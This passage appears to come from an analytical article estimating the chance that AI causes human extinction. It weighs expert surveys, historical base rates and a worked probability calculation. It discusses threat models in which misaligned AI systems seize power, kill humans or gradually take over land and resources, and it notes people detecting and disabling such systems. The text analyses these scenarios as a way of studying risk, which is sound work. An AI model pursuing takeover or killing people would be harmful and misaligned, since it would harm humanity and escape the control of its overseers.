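The surveys of researchers and safety leaders combine extinction with disempowerment, so they can't show how likely disempowerment is to lead to extinction. A respondent who is certain that people will lose power but survive could give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. They argue that evidence for one step towards disaster doesn't establish the next, and they decline to estimate a probability.

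The expert panel's question has a different problem in that it could miss a slow decline of the kind gradual disempowerment might cause. If AI reduced the population by 2% every year, the loss would stay below 10% in any five-year period, yet 87% of the population would be gone after a century.

Other forecasts set the threshold for catastrophe far lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses would count as catastrophic.

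Experts also disagree widely. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of researchers in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

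The risk estimates depend a lot on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies. Most of the safety leaders had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high. People at a public Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer in the 40 to 60% band before it began.

In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Hinton himself says that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, but researchers can test some of the steps that could lead to it, such as how fast robots can build more robots.

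*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts survey question to 241 AI models. Their answer of 10% matches the researchers' latest median, but the models were trained on human writing about AI risk, so the match adds little evidence.

One estimate links takeover to extinction. In a discussion of the safety leaders' survey, a commenter named Buck put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's figures. Multiplying that 35% by a 25% chance of extinction given a takeover puts the chance of such a takeover leading to extinction at about 9%, though the last deaths could come much later.

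### Base rates

Forecasters often start with the frequency of similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected such base rates for superhuman AI.

The comparison closest to domination is the arrival of a much more capable species. It covers extinctions of large animals soon after people reached new lands, projected mammal extinctions, and extinctions of birds on islands that foreign mammals invaded. The share of species lost ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. The geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few high values, was 0.5%.

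He also used past inventions that looked dangerous. None has caused human extinction, but that doesn't prove the risk is zero. With a standard statistical assumption about what to believe before seeing any evidence, the estimated risk from the next invention after $n$ harmless ones is

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

This gives about 6% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81, roughly the range he reports. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how finely someone divides the history of technology. It also depends on the starting assumption, as he acknowledges, because nobody has ever observed a human extinction.

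When he combined all his comparisons in different ways, the average chance of extinction by 2070 was between 0.03% and 4%. He expected AI to control 16 to 26% of the resources that people would otherwise have. On these base rates, AI is far more likely to take over much of what people own than to kill them all. But the 16 to 26% is an expected share of resources, not the chance that AI becomes dominant, so dividing the extinction figure by it would not give the chance of extinction once AI is dominant.

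Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic, and encourages readers to adjust the results. The species comparison is particularly hard to apply because humanity resembles the large animals that died out in needing a lot of land and food, but resembles rats in being numerous, adaptable and almost everywhere. Switching from one comparison to the other could change the estimate more than tenfold.

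### From takeover to gradual dominance

Greenblatt's figures don't apply directly to a world in which AI systems gain power gradually. He counts only cases in which misaligned AI systems seize power, and leaves out power they gain through payment or trade with people in deals they largely honour. That excludes most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. A 25% risk over 300 years equals a steady risk of about 0.1% a year. After a takeover, most of the danger would probably come early, while industry was expanding and people could still fight back. Gradual dominance has no obvious peak, and if the same yearly risk continued for a thousand years, the total would reach 62%. A low yearly risk is reassuring only if it falls over time or if people can regain power.

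The threat route becomes less dangerous if people sell or hand over their power, because AI systems then have no reason to kill them to seize it. Most of Greenblatt's 5% for the takeover itself therefore no longer applies. A state might still kill protesters, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, but it wants obedience and can stop killing once people obey. The 4% for a wish to kill should also fall if AI systems mostly do what their users ask, although some users might want other people dead.

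Competition becomes more important because no single decision-maker can choose restraint. After a takeover by one AI, a slight preference for keeping people alive might settle the matter. In a gradual transition, many companies and governments would each have to leave land and energy for people, even when a rival could gain by taking them. If each of $n$ powers independently has a chance $r$ of holding back, the chance that they all do is

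$$r^n$$

With $r$ at 95%, this is 60% for ten powers and 8% for fifty.

This formula can exaggerate the danger in two ways. First, powers that respect people's property might stop those that don't, by treaty or by force. Second, one power's failure to respect property does not always kill everyone, because a company that covers its own country with solar panels leaves farmland elsewhere. Enough waste heat from one country, however, would warm the whole planet.

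Side effects would probably arrive slowly enough for people to notice them, unless industry grew as fast as it might after a takeover. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

As with the baiji, noticing the damage would help only if somebody could act. Under gradual disempowerment, people would have the most control over industry early on, while it was doing little damage. By the time the damage was obvious, they might depend on that industry for food and income.

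In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) sort the ways humanity could survive into four groups. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that aims to do so. Gradual dominance makes detection less useful, because people could lose their land through thousands of ordinary business decisions, and there may be no system with such an aim to detect. Harmless goals also offer less protection, since this could happen even if each AI served its owner faithfully.

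### An illustrative calculation

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the overall risk from AI into component probabilities and finds no expert estimates of them. The inputs below are invented to show how these probabilities combine and are not a forecast.

Suppose that AI systems have gradually become dominant, and consider the next 300 years. There is a chance $g$ of 50% that machine industry grows until it could use most habitable land and heat the whole planet. Five independent powers would then each have a 90% chance of leaving people enough to live on. If any of them fails to do so, there is a chance $f$ of 40% that nobody survives. The chance $c$ that competition is fatal, given such growth, is

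$$c = f\,(1 - 0.9^5) \approx 16\%$$

Side effects have a chance $h$ of 10% of killing everyone if industry grows this much, and none otherwise. Deliberate killing has a chance $t$ of 2% whether industry grows or not. The total is

$$P = 1 - (1-t)\big[(1-g) + g\,(1-c)(1-h)\big] \approx 14\%$$

Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Input | Starting value | Total if halved | Total if doubled |
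|---|---|---|---|
| Industry grows to planetary scale | 50% | 8% | 26% |
| Nobody survives a failure of restraint | 40% | 11% | 21% |
| Each power fails to hold back | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Side effects kill everyone, given such growth | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| Deliberate killing | 2% | 13% | 16% |

Industrial growth affects the total risk estimate most because both competition and side effects depend on it. Limiting that growth would reduce both dangers, even if nobody knew which was greater.

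Correlation can raise or lower the total. The formula already allows for competition and side effects sharing a cause, and treating them as independent would raise the result only from 14.1 to 14.5%. Correlation between the five powers matters more. If they all held back or all failed together, perhaps because they had signed the same treaty or used the same AI models, the chance of a failure would drop from 41 to 10% and the total to 9%. But if people who lost their land fought back and the machines then killed the survivors, $f$ might rise from 40 to 60%. That would raise the total from 14.1 to 18% if the powers acted independently.

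The calculation also assumes that gradual disempowerment doesn't end in a takeover, although Duvenaud thinks that is the most likely outcome. If there is a 30% chance of a takeover, which would then carry Greenblatt's 25% risk of extinction, and the 14% risk applies otherwise, the total is 17%. Replacing Greenblatt's 25% with the 78% implied by Levin's numbers raises the total to 33%, though the 78% includes futures in which a few people survive in captivity. The deadliness of a takeover can therefore affect the estimate more than any single input in the table, even for people who expect AI to gain power gradually.
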